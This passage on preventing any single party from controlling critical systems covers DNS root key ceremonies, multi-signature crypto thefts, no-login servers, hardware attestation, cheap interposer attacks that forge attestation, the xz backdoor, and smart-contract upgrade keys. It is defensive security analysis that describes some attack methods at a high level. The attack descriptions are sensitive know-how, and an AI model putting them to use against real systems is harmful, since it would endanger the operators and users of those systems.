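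Losing the ability to sign would be serious, because each of these signatures is valid for at most 21 days and staff normally can't prepare them more than 180 days ahead. This became a practical problem during the pandemic, and on 7 April 2020 IANA added to its policy a procedure for producing signatures further ahead in a disaster. A ceremony on 23 April produced signatures for three calendar quarters, and the next one, in February 2021, produced them for three more. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that remote attendance replaced in-person ceremonies until 2022. An officer on a video call can't turn a key in a lock, so the people at the site must have had some other way to open the boxes, and the quorum probably gave less protection than usual during that time.

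That episode also shows who can change the rules. A committee, the Policy Management Authority, must approve any change to the policy or departure from it. The policy gives the crypto officers no vote, even on the rule that requires three of them. They can still refuse to turn up, and viewers might notice if a ceremony broke the published rules.

Governments are another weak point. Both sites are in the United States, and the key holder writing for APNIC points out that its government could keep the foreign officers out. The writer suggests adding a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. Ordinary faults can also delay a ceremony, as when a safe's lock failed and held one up for two days.

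### Replacing the root key in October 2026

ICANN has replaced the root key twice. It planned the first change for October 2017 but delayed it until October 2018 because data from *resolvers*, the computers that look up domain names for other computers, suggested that some weren't ready.

The second key change took much longer than ICANN had hoped. According to Wessels and Arends, who work for Verisign and ICANN, the original plan was to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted it. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but had to abandon it because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the hardware modules. Even when control is shared among seven officers from seven organisations, they can all still depend on one manufacturer. ICANN switched to modules from a different supplier and generated another key in April 2024.

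The new key first appeared in the directory in January 2025. Most resolvers adopt a new root key automatically after it has appeared for 30 days under the old key's signature. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had adopted it.

The switch to the new key took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN had also received reports of problems with some systems and was assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it from the modules that April.

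A routine replacement took two and a half years from the creation of the new key. If ICANN lost the old key without warning, it couldn't use that key to authenticate a new one, and people would have to update many resolvers by other means. ICANN uses the key only four times a year, but it puts a lot of effort into backups because of this risk.

### When one party could reach enough keys

Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game *Axie Infinity*. In 2022, any five of nine validator keys could approve a withdrawal from the pool through which players moved money on and off Ronin. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held four of the keys. Another belonged to an organisation of players, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in late 2021, when traffic was heavy. The arrangement ended after about a month, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 attackers broke into Sky Mavis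 and used those five signatures to take roughly $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

Under the earlier assumptions, thieves would have had a 0.003% chance of stealing a 5-of-9 key from nine independent holders. If one company holds four of the keys, the chance rises to about 1.1%, because the thieves need to breach only that company and any one of the other five holders. If the company can also use a fifth key, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single holder. Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight.

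Multichain, a service that moved tokens between blockchains, had less separation than that. It used threshold signatures and advertised a network of separate computers, each with its own share of the key. In May 2023 Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. In July more than $125 million left its wallets in transfers that the rest of the team could not explain. The team then revealed that all the computers had been running in Zhaojun's personal cloud account. He effectively held the whole key, and his colleagues could not stop the transfers or keep the service running without him.

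The mathematics may have worked correctly in both cases. Multichain's users could not have found the problem by examining its signatures, which would have looked the same if two dozen strangers had owned the computers. A buyer told that a company has split its key should ask whose cloud accounts hold the shares, who wrote the software, and whether anyone ever had the whole key.

### When the holders didn't know what they were signing

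Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its money in a multi-signature account that needed three signatures. On 21 February 2025 its signers approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer. Attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the signing website, and altered the site so that it displayed one transaction and requested signatures for another. The signers' hardware devices received the real transaction but showed it in a form that people can't easily read. The signers had approved a replacement for the program that controlled the account, and the attackers took about $1.5 billion.

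Every signer had a separate key, but they all relied on the same website to see what they were signing. At least one signer should check each transaction with different software, on a device that shows the details in plain language.

In a larger theft the following year, attackers didn't need to fool any signers. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report from Binance, another exchange. In June 2026 an engineer on its wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews for a company that didn't exist, ending with a coding test that contained malware. On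 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.

Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. Within four minutes they had emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million XRP, a digital currency, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. Binance said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. It has promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

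In the theft covered by Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026), the thieves didn't have to steal a key because they could reach a service that would use the keys for them. Splitting a key does little good if a request from one login automatically triggers all the shares. An independent check on each large payment, or an hourly limit on how much the service would sign, might have made the theft much smaller.

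The security firm CertiK counted 11 crypto wallet breaches in November, according to *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026). The breaches accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses that CertiK recorded that month, or about 77%.

### What the Web3Auth rescue revealed

Web3Auth lets people open a cryptocurrency wallet with their Google or Apple account. It has long promoted a design that splits each user's key into shares so that no single party, including Web3Auth, can spend the money. One of its customers was Keplr, which makes a wallet app.

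In early November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in Web3Auth's infrastructure to steal from Keplr wallets. The Hacker News' *Web3Auth Flaw Exploited to Steal Keplr Crypto* (2026) reports that Web3Auth then used the attacker's route to empty other vulnerable wallets before the attacker could, and moved the money into "recovery wallets" with Keplr's help. Bitquery, a data firm, counted at least $6.01 million that Web3Auth moved out of more than 44,000 wallets. Another firm, GoPlus, estimated the theft at about $1 million or more but didn't explain how it got that figure.

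The rescue probably saved many users' money. It also showed that one company could move the money in more than 44,000 wallets without asking their owners, so the smallest controlling group for those wallets was a single party, whatever the designers intended.

That doesn't prove that Web3Auth always had this power or knew about it, because it may have learned of the route from the attacker. The case also doesn't show that secret sharing failed. Keplr spoke of a "private key breach", but in the first days neither company explained how the flaw worked. The attacker might have obtained enough shares to rebuild the keys, or found a way to make the system use them. Keplr said that wallets with a recovery phrase (a list of words the user keeps as a backup) and wallets on separate hardware devices were not affected.

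A rescue of this kind is also hard to tell from a theft. The first transfers came 21 minutes before Web3Auth's first public notice, and Bitquery reported them as stolen funds. It later corrected this, but said it couldn't verify who controlled the recovery wallets. Users had to rely on a list of addresses that Web3Auth published. According to *Web3Auth holds $5.6M with no plan to return funds* (Chowdhary, 2026), the company still had about $5.6 million of the money in early December and no public plan to return it.

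## Running machines that no administrator can enter

The Binance thieves needed only a way into the service that signs transactions. A company's own administrators may have one every working day.

Edward Snowden is the best-known administrator to have used such access against his employer's wishes. In 2013 he was a contractor working as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency, and he copied a large number of classified documents and gave them to journalists. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, then announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90%, largely by automating their work. Technology companies have pursued both ideas, and some now run servers that their own staff can't log in to.

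### Asking a colleague for access

In the simplest arrangement, administrators have no permanent access. An administrator who needs to repair something asks for access, a colleague approves, and the system gives her a login that expires after an hour or so. This is a form of *multi-party approval*, in which software blocks a sensitive action until more than one person consents. It is now an ordinary commercial product. AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2026) describes a feature that lets customers require a team's consent for any operation on a fixed list.

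Temporary access gives a thief less time to use a stolen login and leaves a record of who could do what at any moment. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, adds that the company can use this record to see which requests are most common and build safer tools for those jobs.

A colleague's approval is a tighter check when it covers one specific action than when it covers a whole login session. If Ben agrees that Amara may log in to the payments server for an hour, he has agreed to anything she does there, including installing a program that lets her back in tomorrow. The log will record that she opened a session but may not record what she did, since a knowledgeable insider can easily get round tools that capture typed commands. If Amara asks only to restart the payments program, Ben knows exactly what he is agreeing to.

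Ben also has to feel able to refuse a request. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may approve a suspicious request because it comes from a manager or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having independent staff audit a share of all approvals.

The people who approve each other's requests also usually work on laptops that one department manages, and the booking service had the same weakness. For the riskiest operations, Google makes the engineer who sent the request confirm it on a phone with tighter security. This helps against hacked laptops but not against a dishonest engineer, who would confirm her own request, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

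### Replacing logins with reviewed changes

A company can go further and stop giving people logins for routine work. *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), describes Google's version, in which every change to a live system must be made by automation, checked by software before it takes effect, or made through an emergency route that leaves an audit trail.

They argued for the rule as a protection against accidents as much as malice. They assumed that a healthy on-call rota needs 14 engineers, and that each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. With one team, the chance of at least one such outage is just under 1.4%. With 100 services and 1,400 engineers, it is more than 75%. They estimated from a sample of Google's incident reports that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in its scope, and that this would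 save far more than the rule cost. Google decided which outages counted as in scope, so another company shouldn't expect the same figure.

An engineer working under this rule sends her request to a *safe proxy*, a program that stands between her and the service. The proxy checks that she has permission for this action and limits how much she can do in a given time, so that she can't copy every user's data at once. It also asks an approval service to find a second person, and carries out the request only after that person agrees. It keeps a record of who did what, when and why.

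Google also checks that programs on its live systems come from source code and settings that a colleague has reviewed. Czapiński and Wolafka explained that this check isn't enough by itself, because one engineer could still switch a service off or bring back an old version that passed review but has a known security hole. Those actions have to go through the proxy too.

These controls can fail, so Google kept a way to bypass them. If the approval service fails, an engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, which should alert the security staff. If the proxy fails, she can temporarily join the group with direct access. The old root access therefore still exists, but using it should raise an alarm. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving it to very few people, restricting it to guarded rooms in some cases, and having teammates review each use, because teammates are most likely to notice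 when it wasn't needed. An insider who can cause an outage may be able to create the emergency that lets her act alone, so the smallest controlling group can still be one person, although she would find it hard to stay hidden.

### Servers without a login

AWS says it has no such emergency route on the servers that run its customers' programs. Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that nobody at AWS can log in to these servers or read their memory, and that they have no equivalent of a root user. The servers use a design called Nitro, in which separate cards with their own processors manage the machine. Staff do maintenance by sending commands from a fixed list, none of which can reveal a customer's data.

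AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design in early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the resulting report, assessed seven claims:

- No employee can log in to the underlying server.
- No administrative command can reach customers' content on it.
- No employee can get at content in the server's own storage or on encrypted drives.
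- No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Every administrative command requires the sender to prove who they are and that they have permission.
- AWS logs every use of these commands.
- The servers run only tested and signed software, and no employee can put code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven. They spent several months interviewing senior Nitro engineers and reading AWS's design documents. They did not test anything or examine in detail how AWS had built the parts. They also left out the Nitro cards and their software, the buildings' physical security, and the *hypervisor*, the program that divides one server among several customers. They said they couldn't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them. Their report is good evidence that the design makes sense, but much weaker evidence that the machines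 follow it.

The review helps explain how AWS can manage without an emergency login. The company designed Nitro to tolerate the occasional loss of a server, as in an ordinary hardware fault, so nobody has to log in to repair one. Staff permissions expire quickly, and quotas limit how many servers one person can affect. A malicious administrator could therefore do about as much damage as a minor hardware failure. A hospital with a single server can't copy this, because it has nowhere else to run its records system while the server is down.

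AWS has since done some work on an area that NCC Group left out. According to AWS, a small part of the hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine, controls all access to customers' data. The company kept it small so that its engineers could formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that a model of the program behaves correctly in every possible state.

AWS's engineers still control the servers collectively, because they write the software the servers run. Redford and Kuan found no way for one administrator or developer to make an unauthorized change. But if the company decided to ship a version with a login, the servers would presumably accept it, which is why control over software updates matters so much.

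### How a machine shows what it is running

AWS's customers mostly have to believe what AWS and its reviewers tell them about the servers. *Attestation*, in which hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, gives them something they can check themselves. It usually comes with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that keeps a program's memory out of reach of everything else on the machine, including the administrator's tools. Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

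Suppose a hospital wants an outside company's AI service to read its X-rays, but doesn't want the company's staff to see them. The check goes like this:

1. When the protected area starts up, the hardware computes a hash of the software loaded into it. This hash is called the *measurement*.
2. The hospital's computer sends the machine a random number. The machine replies with a statement that contains the measurement, the random number, and a public key that the software has just created inside the protected area. A key in the chip signs the statement. The random number shows that the statement is new.
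3. The hospital's computer checks the signature, and checks a certificate in which the chip's maker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. It compares the measurement with a published list of acceptable versions.
5. If the measurement is on the list, it encrypts the X-rays with the public key and sends them. Only the software inside the protected area can decrypt them. If there is no match, it sends nothing.

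An administrator at the AI company could still install a version that saves a copy of every X-ray. But this would change the measurement, so the machine would never receive the X-rays.

The hospital still has to trust several parties. The chip maker could certify a key that doesn't belong to a real chip. The people who build the software could put a back door in a version that goes on the list, and whoever keeps the list could add a bad version to it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, says that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". It adds that users must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the chip physically. Any of these parties might be able to defeat the scheme alone, so each belongs in the inventory of who can change what.

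### Monzo's access broker

Monzo, a British bank that runs more than 2,500 small programs on Amazon's cloud, has used attestation to protect a system from the engineers who maintain it.

The system is a broker for temporary administrator access. An engineer who needs to make an urgent repair requests access through the broker, a second engineer approves the request, and the broker issues a login that soon expires. The broker creates these logins from permanent "seed" credentials that it stores. Anyone who copied the seeds could issue themselves logins without approval.

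Monzo's engineers worried about two ways a colleague with temporary administrator access might get the seeds. She could read them from the broker's memory through the machine it ran on, or replace the broker with a version that sent them to her.

Monzo runs the broker in a Nitro enclave so that even an administrator of Monzo's AWS account can't read the broker's memory. The enclave is an isolated virtual machine with no permanent storage and no network connection of its own. All its messages pass through one neighbouring machine, which can't decrypt them.

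Attestation prevents a fake broker from obtaining the seeds. Monzo stores the seeds encrypted, and only AWS's key management service can decrypt them. When the enclave starts, AWS's hardware measures the software in it and signs the result. The broker sends the signed measurement and the encrypted seeds to the key service, which decrypts the seeds only if the measurement matches the approved one. A tampered broker would start normally but would never receive the decrypted seeds.

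Somebody still has to decide which measurement to approve. Two security engineers separately build the program from the same source code and check that they get the same hash. This requires a *reproducible build*, a process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same program, and Monzo had to rewrite some of Amazon's tools to achieve one. The two engineers then use the current version of the broker to get the access they need to install the next one.

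When Monzo described the system, its engineers had been using it every day for more than a year. Taking it over now requires at least two of the bank's engineers instead of one. AWS might still be able to do it alone, because it designs the hardware, signs the measurements and runs the service that decrypts the seeds. A bank that already keeps everything on AWS may accept that risk, since AWS would be a danger to it anyway. The bigger practical worry is probably that if the broker breaks, engineers would need another way in to repair it, and an attacker could look for that route too.

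### Apple's public list of software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists the system's five requirements. "Stateless computation" means that a server uses a person's data only to answer the request and then discards it. "Enforceable guarantees" must come from the technology, not from company policy. "No privileged runtime access" means that Apple's staff have no special access to the servers while they are running, even during an outage. "Non-targetability" means that an attacker can't pick out one person's data without attacking the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" means that outsiders can check which software the servers run.

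Apple puts the measurement of every version of its server software in a *transparency log*, a public record that it can add entries to but can't secretly remove them from. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers running a version in the log can read it. If Apple wanted to spy on one customer, it would have to publish the measurement of the spying software where security researchers could see it. Anyone can monitor Apple's log, whereas Monzo's list of approved software depends on two of the bank's employees.

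Outside researchers do examine the software that Apple publishes for its servers. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid a researcher named Drinor $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw, the kind of mistake that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The award suggests that publishing the software works as intended. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw, because the servers were running exactly the software that Apple had published. A phone also can't check Apple's controls over the system that provisions the servers, but Apple has commissioned an independent audit of them, according to its certification guide.

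At first Apple designed the chips, wrote the software, kept the log and ran the data centres for Private Cloud Compute. In June 2026 it announced that some requests would run on Google's cloud, the first time it had used another company's data centres for the system (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware protection: Nvidia's for the graphics chips that run the AI model, Intel's TDX for the main processors, and a Google security chip called Titan underneath. Apple still controls the software attestation and the log, according to Converge Digest (2026).

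One company used to employ both the people who handle the machines and the people who control the software. Now Google's technicians have physical access to the machines and Apple's engineers decide which software the phones accept, but neither group can do both. But customers now depend on hardware from three more companies, and a flaw in one layer could be serious if the other layers don't compensate for it.

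### Destroying the administrator cards

In at least one case Apple has removed root access for good. Customers who lose all their devices can recover their saved passwords from a group of hardware security modules by entering a passcode. After ten wrong guesses, the modules delete the customer's recovery record, which stops anyone from trying every possible passcode. New software for the modules could have removed that limit, but installing it required administrator cards, and Apple destroyed the cards.

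Apple can therefore no longer correct a mistake in the modules' software. It would have to set up new modules and ask its customers to enrol again. Customers who use up their guesses lose their records, and Apple cannot make an exception for them. Destroying the cards protects the records already in the modules better than future ones, because Apple still writes the phone software that controls where new records go.

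### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

Since 2025, researchers have shown several times that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation with cheap equipment. They use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the server's memory and its socket, to watch or disturb the data passing through.

That data is encrypted, but the encryption has weaknesses. On the servers that researchers attacked, identical data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can learn to recognize it. The processor also can't detect whether the data it reads back is current or an old copy. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026) that Intel's earlier technology for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte.

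| Attack | Made public | Cost of equipment | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under $50 | They read and changed protected memory on Intel's SGX, and falsified attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | 2025 | About $1,000 | They forged attestation for Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, and signing keys from a protected program on an AMD one |
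| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | They forged attestation for Intel's TDX, and interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP |

The costs of Battering RAM and WireTap come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. SecurityWeek notes that both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts for a device that also works on DDR5. The parts cost $159, not including labour or research. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000.

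Chuang and colleagues also tried their attack on real services, including Secret, a blockchain that promises to keep the data in its smart contracts private. Its validators all hold the same master key inside their protected areas, so the researchers could obtain the key to the whole network by breaking into one machine. This is nearly the reverse of splitting a key, because each additional validator gives thieves another place to steal the whole key. In another test, the researchers passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a statement from a different computer, while their own machine ran its programs without protection.

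Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that Intel never promised its technology would withstand them. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. They may not be able to fix existing machines, because Intel has indicated that no update to its current processors can change how they encrypt memory.

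The chipmakers are right about what they promised. A company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and fears a rogue administrator at a keyboard still gets some protection from these chips. But many services use the chips to avoid trusting the machine's operator at all, and some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home. The attacks make the chips nearly useless for these purposes. AI chips meant to restrain their owners have the same problem.

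Guarded buildings don't remove the danger entirely. An attacker needs only one short visit to install the DDRop device, and can do the rest in software if they also control the server's operating system. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a technician, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, or a government that forces the owner to grant access.

*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, which works without physical access to the machine. The attack interferes with how the processor sets up its protections at start-up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a customer's memory or forge attestation reports. In one respect this is more worrying than an interposer, because a cloud provider's rogue administrator could carry it out, and SEV-SNP is meant to keep such administrators out.

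An attacker may also be able to redirect the connection without touching the genuine machine. In research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and that none prevented this. The affected systems included one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

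### Checking who has the machine

Nobody expects repaired chips soon, so some services have started checking where a machine is as well as what it runs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organization sign a certificate for the unique ID number of each processor in its guarded buildings. A customer's computer completes the usual attestation, then checks that the number in the chip's evidence is on a certificate. An attacker with an interposer at home can still produce an attestation, but has no certificate for that machine. In prototype tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD offers one to cloud companies.

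The certificate shows which organization manages the machine, but not whether its technicians are honest. Sakurai's design explicitly assumes that attackers can't get at the organization's own machines. Customers who adopt it must therefore trust the owner of the data centre, even though many of them bought this technology to avoid doing so.

An operator who can't accept the risk of a physical attack could combine these machines with the key-splitting methods described earlier. If five protected machines in five companies' buildings each hold one share of a 3-of-5 key, a technician who attacks one machine with an interposer gets one share and still needs two more. No single maker's chips should hold three or more of the shares.

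## Limiting who can change the software

Every safeguard described so far runs on software, and whoever can replace that software can switch the safeguard off. The Bybit thieves did this by tricking the signers into approving a new program for the account.

Engineers limit the power to change software by requiring more than one signature on a release, having different people build the program and compare the results, recording every release in a public log, delaying changes, or giving up that power entirely.

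### Several signatures on a release

Computers and phones normally install an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature. If a single key produces that signature, anyone who steals the key can send any program to every device. An attacker who controls only the download server can still do harm with genuine files, by offering a device an old version with a known security hole or by hiding that a fix exists.

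The Update Framework, a public set of rules for signing updates that dates from 2010, divides the work among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What its keys sign | What a thief could do with these keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Appoint new keys for every role and take over |
| Targets | The size and hash of each genuine file | Nothing, because devices also check the snapshot and timestamp |
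| Snapshot | Which versions of the file lists belong together | Nothing, because devices also check the timestamp |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest, signed afresh every day or so | Keep devices on an old version until other signatures expire |

A project can require several signatures for a role, such as three of five for the root. It keeps the root and targets keys offline and leaves only the snapshot and timestamp keys on a connected server, so someone who breaks into the server can hold back updates but can't forge one. Replacing the root keys requires signatures from enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones.

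None of this helps if the signers approve a file that isn't what they think it is. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye revealed that attackers had got into the system that compiled SolarWinds' network-management software. Their malware swapped in a tampered source file during each build, and SolarWinds signed the result. As many as 18,000 customers installed it. Requiring five signatures wouldn't have stopped the attack, because all five signers would have received the same bad file.

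### Rebuilding and logging

A reproducible build protects against a corrupt build machine. Several people compile the same source code on separate machines, as Monzo's two security engineers do, and sign the result only if their hashes match. An attacker then has to corrupt every machine. Ordinary builds of the same code differ for trivial reasons, such as the date or a folder name ending up in the finished file, so developers have to remove these differences first.

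The maker could still sign a special version for one customer and send it only to her. A transparency log like Apple's makes this hard to hide if her device refuses any update that isn't in the log.

The device must be able to check that the log contains an entry without downloading the whole log. Logs usually use a *Merkle tree* for this. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is present, the software sends the neighbouring hash at each level, and the device recomputes the top hash. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes 20 hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

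A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing one to the customer and the other to everybody else. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign each top hash and refuse to sign another that conflicts with it. Even an honest log only makes a bad update visible, so somebody still has to examine the update.

### The xz backdoor

The attacker who put a backdoor into xz Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems, became able to publish its releases without stealing a key. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the program for years when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements in October 2021. The following spring, accounts that few people had seen before complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone with more time. Collin, who had written that he was struggling with his mental health,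 gradually shared the work with Jia Tan, who was publishing releases by March 2023.

On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published a release containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it let the holder of a secret key run any command through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Most of the backdoor was inside compressed test files in the public code repository, where reviewers were unlikely to look. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributions download.

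Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about a month later. While measuring a database's speed on a test machine, he noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. Logins also took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March.

Jia Tan had release rights, so the signature was genuine. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, and a transparency log would have recorded the release like any other. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script. Requiring a second person to approve each release might also have worked, but only if that person had time to check it, and the project didn't have enough people who did.

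When Freund found the backdoor, it had mostly reached test versions of Linux distributions. Distributions usually test new software for weeks or months before releasing it to most users, and that delay probably prevented a great deal of damage.

### How an unchangeable program can change

Smart contracts can still be given bad updates. Nobody can alter a contract's code once it is on the blockchain, but *Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains that developers can change which code runs when someone uses the contract.

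*Not so immutable* (Salehi, Clark and Mannan, 2022) describes the most popular method. Developers put two contracts on the blockchain. The first, called a *proxy*, has a permanent address, holds the users' money and data, and passes requests to the second, which contains the working code.

Suppose Alice withdraws her savings through the proxy. The proxy looks up the address of the second contract, fetches the withdrawal code from it, and runs that code on its own data, which includes Alice's balance. To upgrade the system, the holder of the upgrade key publishes a third contract with new code and changes the address the proxy looks up. Alice keeps using the same proxy and may not notice the change.

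The new code can do anything with the money in the proxy. At Bent Finance, a lending and investment service, a single key controlled upgrades. Someone used it to install a version that moved about $12 million in tokens to their own account, then installed a clean version to cover up the theft. Salehi and colleagues write that nobody had confirmed whether the thief was an insider or a hacker.

In one common design, the upgrade function is part of the replaceable code. If a new version leaves it out, nobody can upgrade the contract again. Developers can leave it out deliberately to give up their power for good, but they can also leave it out by mistake.

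### How common are upgrade keys?

*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) reported that about 3% of more than 44 million Ethereum contracts were upgradeable. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.2% of the 50.8 million contracts created up to September 2022 were proxies.

These results are closer than they look. Most proxies pass requests to an address that nobody can change, often because this is a cheap way to make many copies of one program. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that only 32.2% of proxies allowed upgrades, which would be about 4.6% of all contracts. The studies also used different methods, since Qasse and colleagues searched for seven published designs, while Ebrahimi and colleagues identified proxies by how they behaved in transactions.

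Few developers ever use their upgrade keys. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) traced 32,186 Ethereum proxies up to March 2024 and found that only 583 (1.8%) had ever switched to new code. Qasse and colleagues put the share at 0.34% of upgradeable contracts. Liu and colleagues studied only proxies that had published source code and a standard function for looking up their current program, so they probably missed many neglected copies. Qasse and colleagues also say they excluded contracts without published source code, but this is hard to reconcile with their total of 44 million, since Liu and colleagues found only 692,369 Ethereum contracts with published code.

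These percentages are a poor measure of how much money is at risk, because an abandoned experiment counts as much as a contract that holds a billion dollars. In Qasse and colleagues' data, 90% of contracts had only one transaction, usually the one that created them.

Unlike these three studies, one by Salehi and colleagues measured who holds the upgrade keys, covering 7,470 upgradeable systems active between September 2020 and July 2021. A single key controlled each of 3,558 systems (48%), and a known type of multi-signature account controlled each of another 988 (13%). The other 2,924 used voting or an arrangement the researchers couldn't classify.

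These figures are five years old, and blockchain data can't show how many people control a key. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) ran into the second problem in *Lessons Not Learned*, when they reviewed the *bridges* (services that move tokens between blockchains) used by 37 tokens. When they reported single-key accounts to the teams responsible, the most common objection was that a multi-signature or threshold scheme protected the key off the blockchain.

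Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a key. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 60.3 million contracts that found 15 whose upgrade functions didn't properly check who was using them, so potentially anyone could have taken them over.

### Councils that can skip the delay

A time delay requires the holder of the upgrade key to announce a change and then wait before it takes effect. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposed this for digital tokens, so that owners who disliked a change could sell or move their tokens first. It combined the delay with a board of key holders who had to agree on each change.

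A delay also holds up urgent repairs. Many networks therefore have a *security council*, a group that can change the software immediately in an emergency if enough members agree. The council could misuse this power, so who its members are and how many of them must agree matter as much as the length of the delay.

These councils are common in *layer-2 networks*, which process transactions outside Ethereum to save money and regularly post the results there. A bridge contract on Ethereum holds the users' money and pays it out according to those results. Salehi and colleagues point out that anyone who can upgrade the bridge can in effect change every contract on the network, including those with no upgrade key of their own.

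L2BEAT, a research group that monitors these networks, rates how far they have given up such powers. It covers *rollups*, layer-2 networks that post enough data for anyone to check their results. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) defines three stages:

| Stage | Who is in control | Notice of unwanted changes | What the council may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few people or companies | None required | Anything |
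| 1 | Mostly code, but 75% of the council can overrule it | Seven days, if anyone other than the council makes the change | Act immediately |
| 2 | Code | 30 days | Act immediately only on errors that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other |

L2BEAT tightened its Stage 1 rules in 2025 after finding a weakness in how it had judged OP Mainnet, a large rollup. The OP Foundation, which supports that network, could switch off the system that checks results and post results itself. L2BEAT had accepted this because ten of the council's 13 members could reverse a false result. A high threshold like this makes it harder for a council to steal, but it also lets a few members, in this case four, prevent a rescue. L2BEAT's *Stages update* explains that the foundation could in theory have bribed four members to do nothing, posted a false result, waited seven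 days, and taken all the money in the bridge.

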